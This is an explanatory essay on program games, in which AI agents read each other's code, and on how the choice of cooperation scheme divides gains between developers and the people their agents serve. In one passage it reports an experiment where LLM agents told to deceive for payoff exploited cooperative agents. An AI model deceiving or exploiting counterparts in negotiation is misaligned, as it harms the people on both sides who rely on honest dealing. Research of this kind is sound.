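# How the choice of a cooperation scheme divides gains among AI developers and the people their agents serve

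## Programs that read each other's code and the gains they share

In a program game, each party submits a computer program to act for it, and each program can read the others' code before it acts. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, and the field is now usually called open-source game theory ("open source" means only that the other side can read the code). It matters for AI because companies have begun to send software agents to buy, sell and negotiate for people. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that human negotiators have only partial access to one another's intentions, through tone of voice and body language or through more expensive means such as contracts and audits. Programs can reveal their whole decision procedure, and two programs that do so can cooperate where classical game theory predicts that they will not. The parties may disagree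 about how to divide the gains from cooperation. The division depends on how the programs are designed, and the developers who choose the design are often not the people whose money is at stake.

### Games, equilibria and efficient outcomes

A game, in the technical sense, consists of a set of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number for how much the player values that outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most famous example, two players, A and B, each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the traditional payoffs, with A's listed first.

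| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. B is in the same position, so both defect and each gets 1. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, when no player can do better without another doing worse. Mutual defection is the only outcome in the table that is not efficient, since both players would get 3 if they both cooperated. Even the outcome where A gets 5 and B gets nothing is efficient, so efficiency is a weak requirement and has little to do with fairness.

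A player's fallback is what it gets if the players reach no agreement, which in the table is the 1 from mutual defection. The surplus is what the players gain by cooperating, beyond their fallbacks. Here it is 2 for each player, or 4 in total. The split is how they divide the surplus, which is equal here because each player gets 3.

Recent language models behave much as the theory predicts. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four one-shot games of this type and told each model to maximise its own points. Five of the six defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned before answering. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Averaged over all pairings, the models achieved about 7% of the gain from full cooperation.

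### How reading code makes cooperation stable

In another version of the game, the players submit programs instead of actions. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave this version its standard form in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). The paper starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can open and compare with itself. A player can therefore submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program has the same text as its own, and defects otherwise.

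If both players submit it, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If A submits any other program instead, the texts no longer match, B's program defects, and A gets 1 at best (0 if its new program cooperates). A therefore has no reason to switch, and neither does B. The pair is a program equilibrium, a set of submitted programs in which no party gains by changing only its own. Cooperation holds even though the players meet only once and no court or referee punishes cheating, because any change A makes to its program causes B's program to defect.

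Readable code makes cooperation possible but not certain. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, because neither player can raise its payoff above 1 by changing only its own program. Copy-matching can also support many arrangements besides the equal one. Tennenholtz proved this in general, and game theorists call the result a folk theorem.

The copy-matching program is poor engineering because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, imagine someone from a different community writing a slightly different version. The two versions defect on each other, even though both were written to cooperate, because neither finds its own text in the other. A stray comment or a different programming language would have the same effect.

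Later designs drop the need for exact copies. A proof-based program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that two such programs do find their proofs, although the reasoning looks circular. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simulation-based program that cooperates outright with some small probability and otherwise runs the other program and copies what it does. Because of that small probability, the chain of nested simulations eventually ends.

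Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, prove that their proof-searching program never cooperates with a program that defects on it, provided the proof checker is sound. But Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible in practice. A program that uses simulation needs no proof, only the ability to run the other program, but a pure defector can exploit it in the small fraction of cases where it cooperates without simulating. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, extend the idea to players that choose numerical parameters, as in a neural network, instead of readable code.

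All of these are cooperation schemes, which are designs that specify what programs play together and what happens to a program that does not comply. In Tennenholtz's example, programs cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against anything else. A scheme becomes a standard when several independent developers agree to build it into their programs.

### Two schemes, two firms

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is obvious which outcome is the cooperative one. Suppose instead that firm A and firm B each build a negotiating agent, that two cooperation schemes are available, and that each agent cooperates only with agents that use the same scheme.

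| | B uses scheme 1 | B uses scheme 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A uses scheme 1 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A uses scheme 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers come from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), which uses them for a lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky, a textbook game about two people who want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. The two-scheme game replaces the two concerts with two schemes. When the schemes don't match, two agents that were both built to cooperate fail to recognise each other, as the two versions of the copy-matching program did. Both firms then get their fallback of 0.

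Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria. Under scheme 1, firm B gets only 1, but it would get nothing if it switched alone. Both outcomes are also efficient, because moving from either one to the other leaves one firm worse off. Moving from scheme 1 to scheme 2 gives B 1 more and A 2 less. If the payoffs are in money, scheme 1 yields the larger surplus (5 against 4), and A gets four fifths of it. Firm A prefers scheme 1 and firm B prefers scheme 2, but both prefer either scheme to a mismatch. A game like this, with several efficient equilibria that the parties rank differently, is a bargaining problem.

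The game would be easier if the payoffs changed slightly so that both firms got 1 from either matching outcome. They would then face a pure coordination problem, like drivers who must all keep to the same side of the road but do not care which. They could still fail to coordinate, for instance because of a bad communication channel, but neither would have a reason to hold out for one outcome over the other.

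Cooperation is hard in a social dilemma such as the Prisoner's Dilemma because each player does better by abandoning the cooperative outcome while the other sticks to it. In the two-scheme game, a firm that abandons a matching outcome loses out, so copy-matching helps much less. If firm A submits a program that plays scheme 1 with copies of itself, and firm B submits one that plays scheme 2 with copies of itself, both programs will work as intended but the firms will earn nothing.

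Stastny and colleagues chose asymmetric payoffs because reasonable people can then defend different ways to divide the gains. In the ordinary, symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, one outcome gives the players 3 and 2, and the other gives them 2 and 3. Choosing between the outcomes with a fair coin that both players can see gives each of them 2.5 on average, and any rule that treats the players alike selects this method.

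The categories also overlap. In one of the test environments that Stastny and colleagues built, two agents collect coins on a grid. They earn the most in total by always taking the shared coins together, but this favours one of them. The agents therefore face both a dispute over the split and a temptation to grab coins alone. Commercial negotiation is probably more like this game than like either of the small tables above.

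### Developers, users and principals

The labels "firm A" and "firm B" leave it unclear who the parties are. Tennenholtz uses "player" and "programmer" interchangeably, but his motivating example is the simple software proxy that bids on eBay for a user, who normally has not written it. Critch and colleagues distinguish the game that the agents play from a higher-level game in which the designers choose which agents to send. A program equilibrium is an equilibrium of the designers' game, so we can draw conclusions about the users from it only to the extent that designers want what users want.

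The developer and the user of a commercial AI agent are usually different parties. The developer is the organisation that builds the agent and usually chooses its cooperation scheme. The user is the person or organisation that the agent serves. Cooper and colleagues note that the "program" may be a prompt that a human writes and a language model interprets. In that case the user has supplied part of the code, so the two roles can overlap.

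Writers in this field call the party behind an agent its "principal", but they disagree on whom the term covers. Stastny and colleagues use it for the actors who train and deploy the systems, such as two companies, so their principals are developers. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) models several AI systems acting for several humans, and its principals are those humans. In its constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic counts itself as a principal, along with the operators who build products on the model and the end users.

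From here on, a principal is any person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The user is a principal, and the developer may be one too. The payoffs in the two-scheme game belong to the firms. The game does not determine whether firm A passes its payoff of 4 on to its customers as better terms or keeps it as profit, and developer and user can disagree about this.

### Can language models write and read such programs?

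For a long time, the theory was well ahead of the practice. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 open tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code. Attempts to analyze that code failed so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played at random.

Language models changed this, because they can both write code and interpret code they have never seen. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested both abilities most directly, in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. To test how well models read code, they took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public Python library. They gave a model the code of one strategy and asked whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, then ran it to check the answer. To stop models from relying on names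 such as "TitForTat", they also prepared one version of the code with comments removed and class names masked, and another with every identifier scrambled.

The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time on the masked code and 84% on the scrambled code, compared with 50% for random guessing. Smaller models did much better when told to reason first. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40% to 80% on the original code. All the models had more trouble with programs that contain random elements, which is a problem for simulation-based schemes because they rely on randomness to terminate.

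For the writing half of their study, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents running on the open-weight model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten programming rounds. In each programming round, the two programs received each other's code and played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or a coin-collecting game. The agents could then inspect the opponent's program and rewrite their own. Self-interested agents were told only to maximise their payoff, cooperative agents to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and deceptive agents to deceive when this would increase their payoff. The self-interested and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones, but only moderately.

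In a simulation where successful types of agent multiplied, a population playing the Prisoner's Dilemma could become all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on the starting mix. In the coin game, plain payoff maximisers took over regardless of the starting mix.

These results are good evidence that models, even ones that are now old, can read strategic code. They are weaker evidence that reading code sustained the cooperation, because the programs consulted the opponent's code most in the first round of programming and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they moved towards variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move and needs no access to the code. Over ten rounds of play, programs could retaliate against earlier moves, which Tennenholtz's players cannot do because they meet only once.

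Other experiments cover more kinds of games, but not ones in which players contest how to split the gains. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models repeatedly rewrite a program in response to the opponent's code, and the method solved several standard coordination games. Glass used short documents in plain English as strategies instead of code. A language model read both players' documents and decided whether the player holding the money would share it. In a tournament of nine strategies, the winner shared with every strategy that would share with it and no others, while "always share" and "always take" came eighth and ninth. The rules required any sharing to be equal, so strategies could differ in whom they shared with but not in how much they shared.

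## Why stable cooperation leaves the split open

The rules of Glass's tournament fixed the split in advance. Without such a rule, many different splits can be stable between programs that read each other, and Tennenholtz's folk theorem identifies which ones. Asked about the theorem in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld said that in some sense "almost everything can happen", and gave the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first player averages 3.8 and the second 1.8. The second player still has no reason to cooperate less, because the first player's program defects against any program except the agreed one, and mutual defection would give the second player only 1.

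### The worst that the others can do

The theorem needs a floor for each party, which game theorists call its minimax value. Suppose the other parties announce how they will play, including the odds if they randomise, and the party then picks its best reply. The minimax value is what that best reply earns when the others have done all they can to make it earn little. For party i, it is

min over s₋ᵢ of [ max over aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ],

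where aᵢ is an action of party i, s₋ᵢ is the (possibly random) play of everyone else, and uᵢ is party i's payoff.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst B can do to A is defect. A's best reply is to defect too, so A's minimax value is 1, and so is B's.

In the two-scheme game, if firm B always uses scheme 2, firm A can join it and get 2. B can hold A to less by randomising. If B uses scheme 1 with probability q, A expects 4q from scheme 1 and 2(1 − q) from scheme 2, and picks the scheme with the larger expected payoff. B minimises that payoff by making the two equal, at q = 1/3, so A's minimax value is 4/3. Similarly, if A uses scheme 1 with probability p, B expects p from scheme 1 and 2(1 − p) from scheme 2. These are equal at p = 2/3, so B's minimax value is 2/3.

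Both floors are above the fallback of 0, because a firm that knows the other's odds can always secure some matches.

### The theorem and its proof

A set of payoffs is feasible if the parties can produce it, on average, by some combination of choices. Cooper and colleagues give a form of the theorem in which each party can randomise only on its own. In this form, a set of payoffs is the result of some program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and gives every party at least its minimax value.

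To prove the "if" half, we build the programs:

1. Pick the target, meaning the actions (or odds) that produce the payoffs we want.
2. For each party j, write down the play by which the others hold j to its minimax value.
3. Put all of this into a single program text, which every party submits. Each copy knows which party it is playing for.
4. Each copy compares the other texts with its own. If they all match, it plays its part of the target. If only party j's text differs, it plays its part in punishing j. If several differ, it may do anything.

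If everyone submits this text, the target results. If party j submits a different text, every other program detects the difference and switches to punishing j. j's program can read the probabilities in the punishing programs but not the outcomes of their private random draws, so however sophisticated it is, j gets at most its minimax value. Since the target gives j at least that much, j gains nothing by deviating. The same holds for every party, so the programs are in equilibrium.

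The "only if" half is the claim that no equilibrium gives a party less than its floor. With two parties, this follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, which guarantees that each party has a mix of actions that earns it at least its minimax value, whatever the other does. Firm A, for example, can submit a program that ignores B's code and uses scheme 1 with probability 1/3. A then earns a third of 4 if B uses scheme 1 and two thirds of 2 if B uses scheme 2, which is 4/3 either way. If an arrangement gave A less, A would switch to this program. The conclusion also holds with more parties, though the argument needs extra care.

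Conditional commitment is a much older idea than program games. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces it to Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1956 that a bargainer can gain by committing to a conditional choice. In 2010 Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet proved a folk theorem for commitment devices of any kind, with legal contracts and price competition in mind. Critch and colleagues explain that Tennenholtz's programs can randomise while they run, whereas the 2010 devices are deterministic and their designers randomise when choosing them.

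Kalai and co-authors also let a party decline to commit and play the game in the ordinary way, an option that *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes. This gives the party limited protection, because the other devices can react to its refusal and punish it like any other deviator, even though they can't react to the particular action it then takes.

### How wide the range is

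In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3. If A instead defects a fraction d of the time while B always cooperates, A averages 3 + 2d and B averages 3 − 3d. B stays at or above its floor of 1 as long as d is at most 2/3. The efficient equilibria therefore run from (3, 3) to about (4.33, 1), where A takes the entire surplus, and by symmetry from (3, 3) to about (1, 4.33), where B does.

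If the firms in the two-scheme game always choose the same scheme, and choose scheme 1 a fraction x of the time, A averages 2 + 2x and B averages 2 − x. A therefore gets at least 2 and B at least 1, both well above the floors of 4/3 and 2/3. Every mixture of (4, 1) and (2, 2) is therefore an equilibrium, so the theorem rules out none of the splits that the firms might fight over. This holds even if the firms cannot randomise when punishing. B could then hold A to 2 and A could hold B to 1, and every mixture gives each firm at least that much.

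The floor can also lie far below what a party would get if nobody read anyone's code. In a three-player example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 each either give 3 to everyone, themselves included, or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 cannot affect its own payoff, but it can move 3 from player 2 to player 3, or the reverse. In ordinary play, players 2 and 3 both take the 8 and player 1 gets nothing. With readable programs, all three can settle on full cooperation, which pays 6 each.

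Cooper and colleagues use this game to test program designs, but it also shows how cooperation can affect the split. The total rises from 16 to 18, yet players 2 and 3 are each 2 worse off than if player 1 had stayed neutral in ordinary play. They cooperate because of the threat. If player 2 takes the 8, player 3 stops contributing and player 1 takes 3 away, which leaves player 2 with 5. A stable cooperative arrangement can thus make some parties better off by making others worse off.

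### When the programs share no coin

The mixtures in the two-scheme game require the firms to switch schemes together, so both programs must receive the same random signal. If each firm flips its own coin, they mismatch half the time and average only 1.5 and 0.75, half of what a shared coin would give them. Randomising separately is never better than settling on one scheme. Without a shared coin, the only efficient outcomes are therefore (4, 1) and (2, 2), and the firms lose the compromises between them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, a private coin is enough because only one player randomises at any point on the efficient line.

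With a shared coin, the loser might back out after seeing the result. The programs in the proof prevent this because each responds to the other's text. A program that honours only favourable flips has a different text from one that honours every flip, so the other program punishes it however the coin lands.

The parties may be able to flip the coin without a trusted third party. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each party write a string of random bits into its program. The programs then combine the strings with exclusive-or, so each bit of the result depends on every party's bit. If the other parties choose their bits at random, no single party can tilt the result. In a simulation-based scheme, a finite string eventually runs out, and a program that could detect the last step could defect safely. Cooper and colleagues expect long strings to make this very hard to exploit.

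### When parties have secrets

The results so far assume that every party knows every payoff, but a real firm knows its own costs and can only guess at its rival's. Françoise Forges extended the folk theorem to such games in 2013, and in them the set of equilibria does shrink, because an outcome must also be incentive compatible. That is, no party would gain by pretending to be a different type, such as a firm with higher costs. Sometimes this condition excludes every efficient outcome, as in the bargaining problems covered by the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem.

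DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, prove that the extra condition disappears if programs can verifiably disclose what their parties know and can choose whom to tell. In their construction, which resembles the earlier proof, if all the programs match, they reveal their parties' information to each other and play the outcome chosen for those facts. If one party's program differs, the others share information among themselves but not with the deviator, and punish it. The equilibrium payoffs are again all the feasible ones above a floor, which is now the lowest payoff the others can hold a party to when it doesn't know their private information.

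Their example is a dispute between two countries over territory. Country 1 offers a division without knowing whether country 2's army is strong. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. A strong country 2 may therefore keep them out, and if country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, the two go to war. Conditional disclosure avoids the war, since country 2 can reveal its strength only to a program committed to leaving the weak point alone. Conditional disclosure still leaves the border undecided, because any division that gives both countries at least their floors remains an equilibrium.

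How a program discloses information also affects the payoffs. In a 2012 design by Peters and Szentes, the devices reveal their information unconditionally. A party that has to punish a deviator has therefore already revealed information that the deviator can exploit, so the design supports a smaller set of payoffs.

### How the program format favours some splits

The proof uses copy-matching programs, which are fragile. More robust programs, which simulate each other, cannot reach every outcome the theorem allows, and the outcomes they miss are sometimes the ones that split the gains equally.

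Cooper and colleagues analyse two versions of a trust game. Player 1 has $3 and either keeps it or sends it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then be generous and return $4, or be greedy and return $2 in the first version and nothing in the second. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 1 keeps | Sends, player 2 generous | Sends, player 2 greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 3, 0 | 4, 2 | 2, 4 |
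| Second version | 3, 0 | 4, 2 | 0, 6 |

Player 1 can guarantee itself 3 by keeping the money, while Player 2 can guarantee itself only 0. In both versions, the folk theorem permits every efficient division from (4, 2) to (3, 3).

In the first version, the even split requires player 2 to be greedy half the time. The simulation-based program that Oesterheld proposed in 2018 cannot support this split, because it responds only to the single move it has just simulated. If it punishes greed, it also punishes the greed that the parties agreed on, and if it tolerates greed, player 2 will always be greedy. The only efficient division that could survive with this format is 4 for player 1 and 2 for player 2.

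Cooper and colleagues' newer program has a longer memory. It picks a random round in an imaginary series, then simulates all the programs at every earlier round. Player 2 can then be generous in odd rounds and greedy in even ones, while player 1 punishes only greed that occurs in an odd round. Each player gets a payoff of about 3.

In the second version, the newer program has the opposite bias if the players share no coin. Suppose player 2 averages v and secretly adds a small probability q of being greedy. This gains it about (6 − v)q. Player 1 notices with probability about q, independently of whether player 2 is greedy in the actual game, and keeps its money, which costs player 2 about vq. The net gain is (6 − 2v)q, which is positive whenever v is below 3. Cooper and colleagues do this calculation for the division (4, 2), where v is 2, but the same calculation rules out every efficient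 division that gives player 2 less than 3. Player 1's floor rules out giving player 2 more than 3, so the even split is the only efficient division left.

A different pair of programs can sustain (4, 2). Player 2's program is always generous, and player 1's program simulates it twice with fresh randomness and sends the money only if it was generous both times. If player 2's program were instead greedy with probability q, player 2 would average (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is below 2 for any q above zero. Player 1 would therefore want the parties to adopt this design, while player 2 would prefer that they didn't.

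With three or more parties, Oesterheld's program may never end, because each program must simulate at least two others, each of which simulates at least two more. Cooper and colleagues' program does end, and if the parties share a random signal, it can reach every feasible outcome that gives each party strictly more than its floor. Without that signal, no program that works purely by simulation can reach all of these outcomes.

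One example has three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If any defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, and if two do so, the lawyer enforces equal shares of 9 after fees. The other two pirates can therefore punish a defector if they both hire lawyers at the same time.

A simulating program can notice only defections that happen in earlier rounds than its own. Pirate 1 can therefore wait to defect until the latest round that she reaches at least three quarters of the time, and defect from then on. Defecting in return does not punish her enough, because she would still average at least 10.5. The lawyers can deter her only if pirate 2 reaches the following round at least three quarters of the time. But then pirate 2 can do the same from that round, and deterring him requires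 pirate 1 to reach a later round at least three quarters of the time. Her round was already the latest that she reaches that often, so the equal division of 10 each cannot be stable.

A very unequal division is still stable. If pirates 1 and 2 submit programs that always defect, they get 14 each and pirate 3 gets nothing whatever it does. No pirate can gain by switching programs, and the outcome is efficient because 14 is the most that either of the first two can get. So without a shared coin, simulation-based programs can't sustain the only efficient outcome that treats all three pirates alike, but they can still sustain one that leaves a pirate with nothing.

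In proof-based programs, the order of the search affects which scheme is chosen. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that the logic does not depend on what the labels mean. A program that outputs A if it can prove that the other outputs A, and B otherwise, will output A against its own copy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, designers make A the cooperative move. In the two-scheme game, A could stand for either scheme, and two copies will settle on that scheme. If the program falls back on the other scheme when it finds no proof, a firm that prefers that other scheme can get it by refusing to comply. To keep the chosen split stable, the program must fall back on a punishment instead.

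Designers also have to decide what counts as a violation. If B always cooperates and A cooperates 95% of the time, A gets 3.1 and B gets 2.85. A's occasional defection could be a harmless difference in design or a small attempt to get a better split. Oesterheld told Filan that game theory leaves it unclear how harshly to punish such a deviation.

### Does symmetry or simplicity pick the equal split?

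One could object that designers would ignore most of these equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation, at (3, 3), is the obvious target, and there is good evidence that two designers who had never spoken could reach it by each choosing a sensible program. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that simulation-based and proof-based programs cooperate with each other, even though they work quite differently. To reach the 60% arrangement, the designers would first have to agree on the number 60.

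The objection, then, is a strong one for symmetric games. Much of the research is about such games, and Todorov and colleagues, for example, study only symmetric two-player cases. But the argument from symmetry works only if swapping the parties leaves the game unchanged, and swapping the firms in the two-scheme game changes it. The firms could still aim for equal payoffs, which favours scheme 2, but they could as easily aim for the largest total, which favours scheme 1. Choosing between these aims requires a fairness rule, which the folk theorem does not provide.

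Simpler schemes are not reliably more equal either. In the first trust game, the simple arrangement is for player 2 always to be generous, which gives payoffs of 4 and 2. The even split needs a program that keeps track of a schedule of odd and even rounds. Among the pirates, three programs that always hire a lawyer are stable and give everyone 9, though each pirate would get 10 if all three cooperated. Three programs that always defect are just as simple and also stable, but leave pirate 3 with nothing.

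Even in a symmetric game, the equal outcome may be wasteful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. The first slot gives the principals payoffs of 3 and 1, the second gives them 1 and 3, and the third gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Only the third slot gives the principals equal payoffs, but either of the other slots would make one principal better off without making the other worse off. A shared coin flip between the first two slots would give each principal 2 on average, if both agreed to use it.

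Programs that can read each other's code may still fail to agree. Each principal may expect the other's program to insist on its own meeting slot but give way to a program that never yields. The best reply is then to submit a program that never yields. If both principals reason this way, neither program yields and the meeting never happens.

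## The argument that choosing a scheme means choosing a split

The folk theorem leaves many splits stable, so something outside it has to select one. In the two-scheme game, the selection happens when the firms pick a scheme. Once both agents run scheme 1, firm A gets 4 and firm B gets 1 every time they meet, and nobody ever negotiates those numbers. The general argument goes like this:

1. Several efficient schemes are available.
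2. The parties rank them differently.
3. Adopting a scheme settles which outcome the parties play.
4. Switching to another scheme later is costly.
5. Nothing afterwards evens out the result.

Therefore, whoever chooses the scheme chooses the split.

Political scientists made a version of this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Global Communications and National Power*, Stephen Krasner (1991) studied how states govern broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and satellite sensing. Most research on international cooperation at the time focused on problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where better information and monitoring can leave everyone better off. Krasner argued that in communications, states mostly agreed on which outcomes to avoid but fought over which point to choose on the efficient frontier, the set of all efficient outcomes.

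Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, rejected the choice between these two views. A treaty can almost always be written in many ways, so states must first bargain over which deal to make and then enforce it. Programs that read each other's code help a great deal with enforcement, but they don't remove the need to bargain over which deal to make.

Torges makes a similar argument about AI in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems. Torges argues that any choice of equilibrium will favour one system over another, and so will any choice of a rule for selecting equilibria. Torges therefore doubts that developers can safely leave the problem to more capable AI systems, because those systems would first have to agree on a rule and would have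 the same dispute over it.

### Tasks with one efficient outcome

In some tasks, the firms have no conflict over which scheme to choose. One of the models of standard-setting in *Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe, 2003) has two matching outcomes, only one of which is efficient. Suppose scheme 1 gave each firm 3 and scheme 2 gave each firm 1. Every efficient scheme would then lead to the same outcome, so its author would gain no advantage from writing it.

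Such tasks are probably rarer than they look. If the firms can pay each other, a scheme can keep the same outcome and add a fee. If B pays A a fee of 1, (3, 3) becomes (4, 2), which is also efficient. Disputes can also arise without fees. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) gives an example in which two agents on a network can cooperate at either of two points. Both agents do better at either point than without cooperation, but each point favours a different agent.

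There may also be several efficient outcomes but only one that anybody could defend as fair. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with two equilibria, whose payoffs are (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both are efficient, but the second has a lower total, more inequality and a worse result for the worse-off player, so it would not rank higher on any impartial measure of welfare. But the second player gets 1 more from that equilibrium and might insist on it if able to.

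### Agents that swap roles

Suppose the firms' agents play the two-scheme game many times. Under scheme 1, the better role earns 4 and the other earns 1. Firm A gets the better role in a fraction r of the meetings, and firm B gets it in the rest. If they always use scheme 1, A averages 4r + (1 − r), or 1 + 3r, and B averages 4 − 3r. If they always use scheme 2, each gets 2. Both firms therefore prefer scheme 1 whenever r is between 1/3 and 2/3, even though it splits the gains unequally in each meeting. At r = 1/2, for example, each averages 2.5.

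This works only if the scheme depends on the agents' roles and not on whom they represent. A third scheme could follow scheme 1 when A has the better role and scheme 2 when B has it. With r = 1/2, A would average 3 and B 1.5. That outcome is also efficient, so A has a reason to push for it, and the firms again face a bargaining problem.

Many agents never swap roles. For example, a household's shopping agent always buys, and a retailer's agent always sells. A developer that supplies both kinds of agent might find that its own gains even out while its users' gains do not.

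Parties may also avoid disagreement because they don't know which scheme will favour them. Torges expects this to help today's developers, whose ignorance makes their situation more like a pure coordination problem. The scheme they choose can still turn out to divide the gains unevenly.

### Schemes that leave the terms open

A scheme may fix only the language in which agents negotiate, or how they verify each other's promises. The conditional disclosure that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose is one example, because it leaves the division of the territory open. For such schemes, the third premise is false as it stands, because the parties still have to bargain over the outcome. Besen and Farrell (1994), in *Choosing How to Compete*, draw a similar distinction between firms battling to establish a standard and firms competing within one.

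But bargaining needs rules too, and the rules affect the split. In a standard model, two agents divide a sum of 1 by taking turns to make offers. Each agent values a payoff that arrives one round later at only a fraction δ of what it would be worth now. Let σ be the share that the proposer keeps. A responder that refuses becomes the proposer in the next round, which is worth δσ to it today. The proposer must therefore offer δσ and keeps the rest, so σ = 1 − δσ, which gives

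σ = 1/(1 + δ).

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives this derivation and shows that the first mover's advantage disappears as the agents become patient. With δ = 0.5 the proposer keeps two thirds, and with δ = 0.99 it keeps barely more than half. If the protocol allows only one offer, δ is in effect 0 and the proposer keeps everything. Engineers specifying a message format could therefore settle much of the split without intending to, by deciding who makes offers and how long a counter-offer takes.

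Differences between the agents matter even more. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's general version of the model, a proposer A that faces B keeps

(1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_A δ_B).

If δ is 0.99 for A and 0.9 for B, A gets about 92% of the sum when it makes the first offer and about 91% when B does. Skill may matter as well as patience. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites bargaining experiments that found "large disparities" in how good a deal different AI agents got. A scheme that leaves the terms open is likely to favour whoever has the better negotiator or can wait longer.

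A party that foresees this may refuse to join. *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (2026) describes a sequence in which agents first decide, unanimously, whether to adopt a cooperative norm. They then choose which version of it to use, and under one version they must still bargain over a point on the frontier. If that bargaining fails, they return to the non-cooperative equilibrium. A poorer agent's expectations about the later steps can determine whether it agrees to the first.

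### Agents that can change overnight

Physical standards are expensive to change. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, explain that adopting a common electrical plug would require hundreds of millions of adapters and eventually new sockets in many countries. Urpelainen (2009), in *All or Nothing*, argues that incompatible national regulations also become harder to reconcile over time, so states should coordinate before each establishes its own system. AI agents seem to be an exception, because a developer can give them a new scheme overnight.

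Easy updates do not help firm B much, because B gains from leaving scheme 1 only if A leaves too, and A would lose by doing so. Switching is hard mainly because a firm would lose its partner, even though rewriting the code may take almost no work.

B can switch anyway and wait for A to follow. Suppose N meetings remain and A gives in after n of them. B then earns 2(N − n), compared with N if it had stayed on scheme 1, so B gains from the standoff if n is less than N/2. The same limit applies to A, which earns 4(N − n) if it holds out and B returns to scheme 1 after n meetings, compared with 2N if it gives in at once. Either firm would therefore accept a standoff lasting up to half of the remaining meetings if it were sure of winning.

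Torges expects successive releases of AI systems to create this incentive. Fearon describes similar behaviour in trade, where one state, typically the United States, threatens to stop cooperating unless the others renegotiate. So updates make a split less permanent, but they also give a dissatisfied party more chances to reopen the dispute.

Compensation can let the firms choose a scheme without also choosing a split. If the payoffs are in money, the firms can adopt scheme 1 and A can pay B more than 1 but less than 2, which leaves both better off than under scheme 2. They would still have to bargain over the exact amount.

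The argument therefore holds when the scheme fixes the terms, the parties' roles are stable, and they make no side payments. In other cases, whoever chooses the scheme decides only where later bargaining starts and under what rules.

### Lopsided splits and mismatches

Getting a smaller share and failing to cooperate are different harms that are easy to confuse. If both firms adopt scheme 1, their agents cooperate, but B gets the smaller share. If A adopts scheme 1 and B adopts scheme 2, their agents don't cooperate.

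Mismatched hose connectors benefited no city when fire destroyed much of Baltimore in the early twentieth century. Büthe and Mattli recount that crews came from as far away as New York, but many had to stand by because their hoses did not fit Baltimore's hydrants.

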